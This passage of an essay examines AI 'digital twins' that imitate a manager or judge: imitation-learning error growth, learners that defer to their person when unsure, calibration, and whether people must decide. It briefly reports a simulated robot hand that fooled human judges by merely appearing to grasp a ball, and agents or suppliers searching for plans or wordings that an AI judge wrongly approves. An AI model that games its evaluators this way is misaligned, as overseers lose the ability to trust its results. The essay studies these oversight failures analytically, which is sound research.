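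Armstrong and Mindermann think the solution is to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They note that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The manager could also tell her twin that she disowns the refusals, but interpreting that statement would still require assuming that she means it and knows what she wants.

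### Defying the prediction

Another argument is that some choices are unpredictable even to someone with complete data. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven considers a person who wants to prove a predictor wrong. She cares more about this than about getting her best option instead of her worst. She also knows what information the predictor has and can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

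Suppose the information implies that she will approve the request. She can do the same calculation, so she knows the predictor expects approval, and she refuses. If it implies refusal, she approves. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because she works it out for herself. Scriven adds that she can also defeat statistical predictions by choosing an option more or less often than the predictor expects.

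Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven's proof relies on a hidden premise that the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose the predictor needs an hour more than the person spends, and she needs an hour more than the predictor spends. Then they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, it predicts her correctly, and if she can outlast it, it has to guess. For any given person there could be a good enough predictor, even if for any given predictor there could also be a person who escapes it. Scriven needs a single person who escapes every possible predictor, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think there could be one. Giving her unlimited time doesn't fix the proof, since a predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither might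 ever stop.

Their reply seems right, but in practice a digital twin makes it easier for the manager to defy a prediction. She doesn't need to reconstruct the twin's calculation if she can open the program and ask what she will do.

A twin can sometimes allow for the decision-maker's reaction to its prediction. Suppose it announces the probability that she will approve, and she then approves with one minus that probability. An announcement of 50 per cent would be correct. But if she refuses whenever the announced figure is above 50 per cent and approves otherwise, no announcement can be correct. Scriven makes a similar point about elections. The economist Herbert Simon had shown that a pollster can, under some conditions, publish a forecast that comes true after voters react to it. Scriven objects that this can fail when voters' reaction changes abruptly at the 50 per cent mark.

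If the manager can't see or reproduce the twin's prediction, the twin could logically be right every time. She could still toss a coin, leaving any predictor to guess, but few managers want to make their decisions about taxi receipts unpredictable. When the twin decides in her place, she makes no choice that could contradict it.

The argument does matter for testing. A manager who sees her twin's answer before giving her own may react against it or go along with it, and either reaction makes the comparison unreliable. A company that wants to know how well the twin matches her should get her decision first, as Christiano's plan does with its human overseer.

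### A person who changes because of the twin

Even a twin that matched the manager perfectly at first might not match her a year later, partly because using it had changed her. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue more generally in *Human–AI Safety* that the effects of an AI's outputs can't be judged in isolation, because they depend on how people respond over time.

The manager's engineers might learn that the twin is more likely to approve requests that mention training, and start mentioning it in all of them. She sees only the requests that the twin passes on to her, so she comes to think that her staff ask for strange things, and she loses touch with ordinary prices. The twin learned from her when she still read every request, but her view of them has since changed.

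Retraining can make matters worse. Suppose she approves 70 per cent of borderline requests, and each round of training produces a twin that approves one percentage point more than the record it learned from. The first twin approves 71 per cent. If it handles nine requests in ten and the next twin trains on the whole year's record, then:

new error = 0.9 × old error + 1

The error grows from 1 point to 1.9, then 2.71, and eventually settles at 10, so later twins approve 80 per cent. The company could restrict training to decisions she made herself, but there would be few of them, and she would have made them after a year of working with the twin.

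Defenders can answer that people change anyway, as measurements of how consistently they repeat their own answers show. A new deputy would also change the manager's habits, but that wouldn't prove that deputies can't work. A twin that kept learning from her could follow many of the changes, but some of its apparent success might come from her changing to match it. If she reads its decisions every week and gradually adopts its standards, they will agree more often even if the twin learns nothing. To separate the two explanations, the company would need something to compare her with, such as similar managers who had no twin.

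### Searching for the twin's mistakes

Branwen wants a twin to supervise other AI agents. The twin would have to judge plans those agents choose, and a small error rate can become a large one in that role.

Suppose an agent drafts 10,000 plans for cutting the department's costs, and the twin scores each from 0 to 100 and approves those above 50. The twin approves all 2,000 plans that the manager would approve, plus 100 that she would refuse. It refuses the rest, as she would, so it agrees with her on 99 per cent of the plans. If the agent picks an approved plan at random, the chance that she would have refused it is 100 in 2,100, or about 5 per cent.

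Suppose the agent ranks the plans by the twin's approval score and picks the top one. The good plans score at most 95. Five of the bad ones score higher because the twin makes an error, such as counting a delayed payment as a saving. The top five plans are then all bad, so the agent picks a bad plan even though the twin is right about 99 per cent of all the plans.

A high score can come from a good plan or from a large error in the plan's favour, so a search for high scores tends to find both. Ranking by approval would avoid the wrongly approved plans if they were all borderline cases that scored just above 50. Searching more plans raises the risk of including an extreme error. If one plan in 10,000 has such an error in its score, a search through 100 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. That chance rises to 63 per cent for 10,000 plans and nearly 100 per cent for 100,000.

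Something similar happens with human judges. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball. The judges approved these attempts, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

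The agent can also be human. A supplier could try 500 wordings of an invoice on a manager's twin until it approved one, whereas the manager would probably become suspicious after the third.

This argument is much weaker for a twin that writes its own plans by imitation, because it would write the sort of plan the manager usually writes instead of searching for the one that scores highest. For a twin that judges plans, the company can limit how many an agent may submit. It can also have the manager read the few top-ranked plans, which takes far less time than reading 2,100. She can catch the mistakes she recognises, but she may miss others, as people did when they watched the videos of the robot hand.

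### When an exact copy isn't enough

Even a twin that always matched its person could decide badly, because people do. The computer engineer Wei Dai calls the human versions of the faults that researchers worry about in AI "human safety problems".

One of those faults is distribution shift, in which a system meets cases unlike those it learned from. A person's values also developed in a limited range of situations. The manager is sensible about conference fees, but nobody knows how she would behave with control of a national budget, or with a thousand copies of herself making decisions faster than she can think. Her answers in those situations might be close to random. Another fault is that a determined search can find inputs that make a system fail. For people, these might be irresistible temptations or wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. An exact copy of the manager would fall for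 the same ones she does.

People have some defences. They can reason slowly about a situation their instincts misjudge, their instincts can stop them when a clever argument leads to something horrible, and they can talk to friends. These checks often work, though cults show they can fail even when only other people are doing the persuading. A twin that decides alone and at high speed would lose the help people get from colleagues and a night's sleep. One proposal is to let an AI take its aims from idealised people, such as emulations living in familiar and supportive surroundings, but nobody can build such emulations yet.

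Copying someone's judgement also copies the limits of what she can see. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator in terms of features, meaning aspects of an outcome that she cares about. The true value of an outcome to her is:

value = sum of (how far each feature is present × how much she cares about it)

Her feedback uses the same weights, but applies them to what she believes is present:

feedback = sum of (how far she believes each feature is present × how much she cares about it)

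Suppose the manager gives delivered goods a weight of 10 and fraud a weight of −50. A supplier sends a forged delivery note and no goods. The true value is −50, but she believes the goods have arrived and there is no fraud, so she rates the outcome at 10. Lang and Forré don't discuss copies of evaluators, but it follows from their model that an exact copy of her with the same information would also rate it at 10. If she reviewed her twin's decision, she would approve it.

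Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believes. If the company knows she thought the goods had arrived, it can treat her approval as evidence that she values delivered goods, not forged notes. They prove that this method can recover her values completely if her beliefs about what she observes cover, in a mathematical sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. The work is theoretical, and knowing someone's beliefs in that much detail would be difficult. For the invoice, it would be easier to send someone to the warehouse to check whether the goods had arrived.

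### Impossible or only hard

The impossibility proofs all depend on conditions that someone may be able to change. The car without a side camera can't match the driver, but engineers can fit a camera. Behaviour alone can't reveal what the manager wants, but adding a few assumptions about mistakes may be enough. Even if Scriven's proof worked, it would apply only to people who wanted to defy a prediction and could work out what it was. Changes in the manager and searches for the twin's errors make a perfect match hard to reach and harder to keep, but they don't rule it out.

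Proof that no twin can be perfect would not show that review must be permanent. No human deputy matches the manager perfectly either, yet she goes on leave without asking to see every receipt. Review is worthwhile if it catches enough costly mistakes to justify the time, whether or not the twin's faults can be fixed in principle. If the twin wrongly approves one taxi receipt in 200, and each mistake costs $30, reading them all saves at most 15 cents a receipt.

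The best argument for permanent review is that conditions keep changing. Suppliers find new tricks and the manager changes her mind, so a year of good decisions becomes weaker evidence of how well the twin will handle new requests. Someone would have to keep taking new samples to find out whether the twin still matches her. That is a reason to check some of its decisions indefinitely, but not to approve each one before it takes effect.

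## The case for a twin that asks its person when it is unsure

A partial twin that would get one request in ten wrong could still be safe to use if it could tell when it was likely to be wrong and deferred those requests to the manager. Each answer from the manager also teaches it something, so it should need to ask less often. Branwen relies on this when he estimates that his Guardian Angels could act alone more than 99 per cent of the time.

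Computer scientists have proved that some idealised learners ask when they are unsure. It is much less clear that a language model can do this for a real manager.

### How small errors grow

If the manager's requests are unrelated, a twin that errs on 1 per cent of them will keep erring at about that rate, because approving the wrong taxi receipt on Monday doesn't affect Tuesday's requests. But in a negotiation with a supplier, each message affects the reply. If the twin offers too much in its third email, the supplier will expect a generous buyer, and the twin will have to continue a conversation that the manager would never have got into. Her records contain little about how she would handle it, so the twin is more likely to make another mistake.

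Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the imitator picks the wrong action in a situation the person would have reached, and let T be the number of linked steps. With plain copying, the expected number of errors can grow as fast as:

T² × ε

With better training, and in tasks where it is possible to recover from a bad step, the limit falls to:

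T × ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a short calculation. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the imitator never recovers, it loses that step and every later one, T − t + 1 in total. Adding up these losses, weighted by their probabilities, for a twin with a 1 per cent error rate gives the following figures.

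| Linked steps (T) | Steps lost if the twin never recovers | Upper limit, T² × ε | Steps lost if it always recovers at once, T × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 37 | 100 | 1 |

For a twin that can't recover from an error, lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 makes the loss about seventy times as large. A 1 per cent error rate that is excellent for handling receipts is therefore far too high for a hundred-step negotiation.

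The best-known form of better training is an algorithm called DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, the expert marks what she would have done in each situation it reached, and those situations and her answers are added to the training data. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The manager could do the same by letting her twin draft a practice negotiation and writing what she would have said at each point, including just after the twin's mistakes, so that it would learn how she corrects them. This helps only with mistakes she can correct. For example, she can follow a generous offer with a tougher one, but she may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

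Later work makes plain copying look less fragile. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied people who always act the same way in the same situation and follow one rule throughout the task. For such people, the number of recorded examples that a good copying method needs grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than to its square, and asking them questions brings no general improvement. But when a person's choices vary, as when a manager approves a borderline request seven times in ten, the number of examples needed still grows with the square of the task's length in the worst case.

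Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, make a much stronger case for asking because they judge the learner by a different standard. They compare it with how the person would behave without her lapses, whereas Foster and colleagues compare it with how she actually behaves. They show that a learner with only her records may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a learner that asks can avoid this. For example, if she departs from her own better judgement at three steps in ten, only about one record in 1,250 contains twenty good steps in a row, and a learner that can ask doesn't have to wait for one.

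### A learner that asks when its models disagree

DAgger assumes that the learner can practise, and many real tasks allow no practice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart the relationship with a client after a bad email, and no simulation covers everything clients might want. Their learner therefore starts work at once, knowing nothing, and asks the person it imitates whenever it needs to. At every step it does the following:

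1. It gives each candidate model of the person a weight, based on how well the model predicted the choices she made herself.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
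4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks her to choose.

Suppose three plausible models of the manager give a 60, 70 and 80 per cent chance that she approves the $900 conference request. The twin takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so it approves 60 per cent of the time, refuses 20 per cent of the time and asks her the remaining 20 per cent. If the 70 per cent model is correct, she would approve 70 per cent of the time and refuse 30 per cent, so the twin takes neither action on its own more often than she would.

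Suppose that the two plausible models are the price limit and the budget check, and that they give opposite rulings, each with probability one, on a request from an overspent team. The lowest probability for each action across the two models is zero, so the twin always asks, and her answer eliminates one of the models.

The learner asks the manager when it doesn't know her odds of approving, not whenever the decision is close. If every plausible model gives a 50 per cent chance of approval, the twin tosses a coin and never contacts her. That is right for a same-odds twin, but it would unpleasantly surprise a manager who expects to hear about every hard case.

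Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on an imaginary travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by making four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local food, and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and each feature, she says yes with a fixed probability of one third, two thirds or 1. With three possible values for each of the 12 probabilities, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her. A client leaves if the recommendations make some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the true set.

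The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times, for 32,768 steps each time. The learner asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client ever left. It asked on 1.5 per cent of steps, but most steps require no decision because no client wants a recommendation. Clients make requests in three eighths of the steps, or about 12,300 times per run, so the learner asked questions on roughly 4 per cent of real decisions. This is still impressive for a learner that began knowing nothing about the employee, but it had the advantage that its list of half a million candidates was certain to include her.

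Designers can't weigh every possible model of a person. A practical substitute is to train several neural networks on the same examples and treat their disagreement as doubt. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, did this with ten networks that learned to balance a simulated pendulum, and also tested the method on a simulated running robot. The learner acts only if its networks roughly agree and its action is close to the expert's. For the same loss of safety, checking for agreement trained a better learner than checking for closeness to the expert. This matters for a digital twin because comparing every action with the manager's would mean asking her every time.

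### Why the questions become rarer but may never stop

Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much their learner asks. Let θ be the probability that it asks at a given step, A the number of possible actions, and w the weight that the true model of the person has at the start. Then, over an endless future:

expected sum of θ³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³

The travel agency has 17 possible actions: 16 combinations of the four choices, plus doing nothing. If all 531,441 models start with equal weight, w is 1/531,441. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the sum of the probabilities over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The theorem's limit is therefore uninformative for this run, in which the learner did far better than its guarantee.

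A larger α would lower the limit, since the learner would consider fewer models and ask less, but the learner would also be more likely to drop the true model. The chance that it ever does so is at most α/w, which is about one in 190 million in the travel agency. Even if the designers raised α almost to w, the largest value for which the paper's other guarantees hold, the limit would still be about 3 × 10²⁵.

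The theorem does establish that the learner asks less and less often, because an endless sum of positive numbers can be finite only if the numbers shrink towards zero. The total number of questions can still be infinite, because the cubes of the probabilities can have a finite sum even when the probabilities themselves do not. Suppose the probability of asking at decision number t is 1/√t. The cubes add up to about 2.6 over all time, but the questions never stop. The manager can expect about 200 in the first 10,000 decisions (2 per cent) and about 2,000 in the first million (0.2 per cent).

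Another theorem in the paper shows that a disaster that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the learner in charge. This is the property a company would most want from a digital twin, but the guarantee is again very weak. It would be meaningless in the travel agency unless the disaster's original probability had about 27 billion billion zeros after the decimal point. The paper leaves open whether better limits are possible. It suggests asking the person many times in a row at the start, which would often give the true model a much larger weight before the learner begins to act.

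### When one mistake can't be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study settings where a single error, such as a car crash or a serious medical mistake, can be irreparable. In each round, their learner sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never observes that chance. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances in each round, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

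Their first result is that, in general, a learner either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible cases into many small groups. The right answer in one group gives no clue to the right answer in another, so the learner has to guess in any group it hasn't asked about.

Suppose a million decisions are spread evenly over 10,000 groups, and the learner asks 1,000 questions, each in a different group. It guesses in the other 9,000 groups and is wrong about half the time, which makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. In a version of the paper's construction, each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. It could be safe here by asking in all 10,000 groups, but for any learner whose question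 rate falls towards zero, there is a harder problem with more groups.

Their positive result adds conditions under which old answers do help with new cases. The learner then performs almost as well as its mentor over a long enough period. The extra chance of catastrophe and the rate of questions both approach zero. It needs all of the following:

- **A fixed mentor.** The mentor gives the same answer to the same case every time.
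- **Learnable rules.** The learner knows what kind of rule the mentor follows, and rules of that kind can't fit every possible pattern of answers. Price limits qualify. If the manager refuses a $400 request because of its price, no price limit would let her approve an otherwise identical one for $900.
- **Limits on trickery.** Nobody can choose the exact cases the learner meets, only a range from which they come. The learner can do without this if even an opponent who chose every case could force only a limited number of mistakes. With price limits in whole dollars up to $1,000, an opponent could force fewer than ten, because each one rules out half the remaining limits.
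- **Similar cases.** If an action was right in one case, it is nearly as safe in a very similar case.

The learner keeps a weight for each rule the mentor might follow, and usually acts on a rule chosen at random according to those weights. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor a question and lowers the weights of the rules that gave the wrong answer. It also asks before taking an action in a case unlike any in which it has seen the mentor take that action.

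This version only has to avoid disaster, not get anything useful done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must also do well in a world their actions permanently change. Its example is a choice between two doors, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, with no way back. A learner can't use trial and error here because it can't undo a wrong choice, but it can ask a mentor first. The paper proves that, under conditions much like those above, the learner's average shortfall from the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both approach zero.

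The progress is extremely slow. If ten numbers describe each case, then, ignoring smaller terms, the maximum question rate given by the formula halves only when the number of decisions grows about four million times, or about four trillion times with the 2024 paper's formula. The 2025 authors say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure perfectly how similar two cases are, which no existing system can do. They expect that starting with a set of recorded decisions could help a great deal. A manager's twin would normally have such a set.

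### Whether a real person fits the theorems

All of these guarantees compare the learner with the person who answers its questions, so they don't protect against that person's mistakes. If the manager would approve a forged invoice, asking her doesn't help. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where nobody could serve as a mentor who is nearly always safe, it may be better not to use the AI at all.

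They also rely on realizability, the assumption that the true decision-maker is among the models the learner can represent. Cohen and colleagues make this easier to satisfy by allowing a huge range of models, which may depend on everything that has happened so far and may include chance. The manager's bad nights needn't break the assumption, because a model can treat their effect as random. The lunchtime rumour about a bankrupt supplier is a more serious problem, because a model that refused suppliers at random would usually refuse the wrong ones.

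When the assumption fails, the twin may not ask at all. Suppose every model it can represent looks only at price, while the manager also looks at the team's budget. A $900 request arrives from an overspent team. The plausible models all predict approval, so the twin doesn't ask. The method can't protect the manager from a mistake that all the twin's models share. Cohen and colleagues list realizability as one of the main weaknesses of their work and admit that it is often unrealistic. They think it plausible that a good approximation of the person would keep bad events rare, but they don't prove it.

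Including a wider range of models makes this failure less likely but weakens the guarantee, because each model starts with a smaller weight. If it takes 1,000 bits to pick out the manager, in line with Branwen's estimate, the starting weight of her model is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the limit on questions exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰. The travel agency case suggests that actual performance could be far better, but the theorem does not prove this.

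The assumption of a fixed mentor is harder to reconcile with real people. A manager who approves the same borderline request on seven days in ten doesn't have the fixed policy that Plaut and colleagues need. Cohen and colleagues allow her answers to vary, and so do Sekhari and colleagues. Sekhari and colleagues' learner predicts her margin, which is the probability of her most likely answer minus that of her second most likely. For the borderline request, the true margin is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The learner asks when the predicted margin is small compared with its uncertainty about her. The limit on how many questions it asks is higher when more of her true margins are close to zero, so a person with many close calls may be asked many more. In simulated pole-balancing, the learner performed as well as learners that always asked, with far fewer questions.

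She may also change her mind for good. Suppose she decides, after a bad trip, that nobody should travel to one-day events. The twin has seen dozens of these requests and is sure she approves them, so it doesn't ask. A model like Cohen and colleagues' could in principle include the change, since the model may depend on her whole history, but the twin still needs an answer from her to learn that she has changed her mind.

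A company can deal with this by having the twin ask some questions at random, however confident it is. If the twin checks 2 per cent of all decisions and one-day events make up 1 per cent of requests, it will first check a request for a one-day event after about 5,000 decisions on average. At 40 requests a week, that is well over two years. The manager would do better to tell the twin about her new policy, but she may forget to. Either way, a twin that has to keep up with a changing person must keep asking some questions.

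The travel agency's clients also react the same way to a recommendation no matter who made it. The strongest theorems of Cohen and colleagues require this, but people in offices don't always behave that way. An engineer may accept a refusal from the manager but appeal the same refusal from the manager's twin. Events then unfold differently even if the twin copies the manager perfectly.

### Whether language models know when they are wrong about someone

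Most current digital twins produce an answer and perhaps a confidence figure, rather than keeping a ranked list of models of their principal. Whoever runs them decides which answers to accept. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the aim as making few errors on the cases the model answers and abstaining from the rest. This works well only if confidence is a good guide to error. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a calibrated twin is 80 per cent confident in each of 100 rulings, about 80 of them are right.

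*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested digital twins that pass a question to their person when they are unsure. The twins stood in for people who do online research tasks, and they answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The system measured a twin's confidence by the probability that the language model gave to its chosen number. If that probability was above 75 per cent, the system kept the twin's answer, and otherwise the person answered. The twins handled 51.1 per cent of the questions without their person.

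On the questions they handled, the twins were off by 0.97 points on average, which is an accuracy of 0.84 by the formula used for most digital twins. A model that always answered 4 would be off by 1.71 points if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, although real answers often bunch together, which makes guessing easier. The paper describes the result as highly accurate. It would disappoint a manager, who would still have to decide half the cases and whose twin would typically be off by about a point on the rest. The 0.97 alone also doesn't show whether the system deferred on the right questions. To show that, it would have to be clearly lower than the twins' error on the questions they deferred to their person.

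Taking confidence from the model's probabilities, rather than asking the model how sure it is, was probably a good choice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer questions and then gave them a chance to abstain. In nearly every combination of model and question set, stated confidence predicted whether a model would stick to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A score based on the model's probabilities predicted both about equally well.

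Predicting both equally well can still mean predicting both badly. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, the two kinds of stated confidence scored 0.55 and 0.56 for Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model. The probability-based score reached 0.62. Stronger models may do better, but these questions have public answers, while a twin has to judge its knowledge of one private person, about whom it may have read only a few pages.

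The manager's twin should be easier to calibrate than a general chatbot because it can only approve or refuse. *Trust but Verify* notes that language models are hard to calibrate partly because they spread probability over many possible completions. The paper proposes a different way to get a measure of confidence, in which one model defends an answer and another looks for weaknesses before accepting, challenging or rejecting it. This might catch a misread invoice, but it seems less likely to catch a mistake about the manager's preferences unless the second model has information about her that the first lacks.

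A company can also set the threshold by testing. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses any confidence score and a set of questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, it measures the error rate among the answers the model would give and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the threshold that lets the model answer most often while keeping the error rate below a chosen target.

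Suppose the manager will tolerate errors on 5 per cent of the decisions her twin makes alone. She rules on a batch of past requests herself, and the twin's confidence is above some threshold on 200 of them. If the twin got four of those wrong, its measured error rate is 2 per cent, and she can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 4.6 per cent, so the threshold passes. With six errors, the measured rate is only 3 per cent, but the true rate could be nearly 6 per cent, so the threshold fails.

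This procedure gives a guarantee even when the confidence score is poor, but the twin then has to ask more questions. If the twin errs on 10 per cent of requests and its score doesn't help predict which ones, no threshold will reliably get the error rate below 5 per cent, and the twin will have to ask about everything. But the guarantee covers only requests like those in the test, so it no longer holds when conditions change, which is when she most needs the twin to ask.

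### What a question is worth

Even a well-calibrated twin should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Suppose it makes 1,000 separate decisions and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the errors are among the 200 decisions it is least confident about, and the other 40 are among the remaining 800. Each review takes the manager 1 unit of effort, and she corrects every error she reviews. Reviewing the 200 least confident decisions would take 200 units of effort and correct 60 errors, while reviewing the rest would take another 800 units to correct 40 more.

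| | An error costs 5 | An error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 5,000 |
| Deferral: she reviews the 200 least confident | 400 | 2,200 |
| Full review | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When an error costs 5, deferral is the cheapest policy. The manager spends 200 on reviews and pays 200 for the 40 errors that get through. When an error costs 50, those 40 errors cost 2,000, and she should check everything.

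The turning points depend on the error rates. In the group of 200, 30 per cent of decisions are wrong, so reviewing them is worthwhile once an error is more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, times as bad as having to do a review. In the group of 800, only 5 per cent are wrong, so an error must be more than 20 times as bad. Deferral is therefore best when an error is between 3.3 and 20 times as bad as a review. Below that range she should let the twin decide without review, and above it she should review every decision, because too many of the twin's confident decisions are wrong.

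Most of the benefit depends on the confidence score. If she reviewed 200 decisions at random, she would catch only about 20 errors. If each error costs 5, the total cost would be 600, which is worse than no review. To break even, she would need to catch at least 40 errors in 200 decisions.

The example also assumes that the twin's confidence separates errors from correct decisions better than the evidence suggests. If that confidence only sorts decisions into these two groups, its AUROC is about 0.72. Gemma 3's probability-based score achieved 0.62 on factual questions, and a similar split at that level would put about 42 errors in the group of 200. When an error costs 5, deferral would then cost 490, barely less than the 500 for no review. The weaker kind of stated confidence achieved 0.55, which would put about 29 errors in that group and raise the cost to 555, leaving the manager worse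 off than with a twin that never asks.

A twin that deferred one request in five would send the manager eight questions in a week of 40 requests and hold those requests until she replied. The delay would be fine for a request for a monitor but awkward if a supplier wanted an answer by noon. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator, built by other researchers, that groups its questions. It starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and stops when the estimate falls below a lower one. It asks more questions overall but interrupts less often.

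Real requests also differ in what a mistake would cost, so a single confidence threshold wastes some of the manager's time. The twin would do better to ask when the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes $5 worth of her time. If the twin is 80 per cent sure about a $20 taxi receipt, the expected loss is $4, so it should decide alone. If it is 99 per cent sure about a $10,000 invoice, the expected loss is $100, so it should ask.

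## The case that people must decide however accurate the twin is

Some philosophers and lawyers think certain decisions need a person even when a machine would get every one of them right. Their view conflicts with the rule that a twin should refer a decision to a person only when the expected harm from an error outweighs the burden of asking. Under that rule, a twin that never made errors would never refer a decision to anyone.

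Suppose a judge has passed 2,000 sentences, and her digital twin, given the same files, matches all of them. While she is asleep, the twin sentences a burglar to three years in prison. The next morning she reads the file and realises that she would have given him the same sentence for the same reasons. Any objection to the twin deciding the case would therefore have to be about something other than the length of the sentence.

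People may object that nobody was accountable for the sentence, that the twin held no judicial office, that no human listened to the burglar, or that the judge had no chance to change her mind. She could correct some of these problems in the morning, but not all of them.

### Someone has to answer for it

Suppose a burglar's mother asks why her son got three years instead of two. The person responsible for the sentence owes her an explanation and may be criticized if it is poor. A digital twin can generate reasons, but nobody can discipline it, and it faces no consequences if the reasons are bad.

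Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that it can be unjust to let a machine make decisions such as imposing a life sentence or refusing to pay for life-saving treatment, even if human experts agree with the result. On this view, respect for the person requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision. It also requires some regard for shared vulnerability, and a twin does not share that vulnerability because, unlike a judge, it cannot lose its freedom or fall ill.

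Afrouzi (2024) argues more narrowly, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, that an AI's legal rulings would lack a normative rationale, meaning reasons that justify them, even if nobody could tell them from a human judge's. A digital twin's text might match the judgment the judge would have written, but on this view the twin's ruling would still lack such reasons.

Cox (2026) doubts objections that rest on explanation, because human judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do either. A judge torn between deterrence and mercy may settle on three years without being able to show that three is right. That weakens the demand for a full justification, but she can still tell the mother that she was torn and how she decided.

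She could also adopt the twin's sentence in the morning and answer for it from then on. So the argument from responsibility requires a responsible person, but it doesn't clearly require her to be awake when the twin decides. The exception is a decision that nobody can undo by morning, such as turning off a ventilator.

### The office belongs to a person

A correct prediction is evidence of how someone would use a power, but making the prediction doesn't exercise that power. If a law professor who knows a judge's mind perfectly takes her place and passes the sentence she would have passed, that sentence has no legal force, however accurate it is. Likewise, a woman who knows exactly how her husband will vote may not fill in his ballot without his authority.

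This argument applies even to a perfect twin, but only while the rules stay as they are. A legislature might be able to give the power to a machine if the constitution allowed it. Tamez and Symons, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, distinguish human dignity, which can't diminish, from the dignity of judicial office, which can because it depends on the office's role and social position. Whether people would respect courts less once twins sat in them is an empirical question, but if they did, the courts would lose some of that dignity even if the sentences stayed the same.

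### A claim to be heard

The burglar wants to explain that he looks after a sick brother. The objection to a twin is that no human would hear him, even if it took his statement into account exactly as the judge would. *AI in the Courtroom*, a study of the right to a human judge, interprets the European right to a fair trial in light of human dignity. It warns that defendants may be dehumanised if they face no human judgment or empathy, and concludes that human judges should stay at the core of the process.

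The best-known case against such a right is Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tests four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He finds that none supports a general right.

Huq's argument about taking part starts from American criminal trials, where defendants may choose their lawyers or represent themselves. He thinks this right mainly protects the choice of who speaks for them, since most defendants speak through a lawyer and strict rules limit those who don't. He also doubts that a human decision-maker always shows more respect than a machine. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a hurry and may dislike her. He notes that people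 find Woebot, a therapy chatbot, easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

Huq suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. He uses "calibrated" loosely to describe a system that has sound training data, meets industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. He would still keep machines from making decisions with an ethical element, because he thinks they lack the ability. That reason gives little ground for excluding the twin in the thought experiment, which reproduces the judge's ethical rulings without fail.

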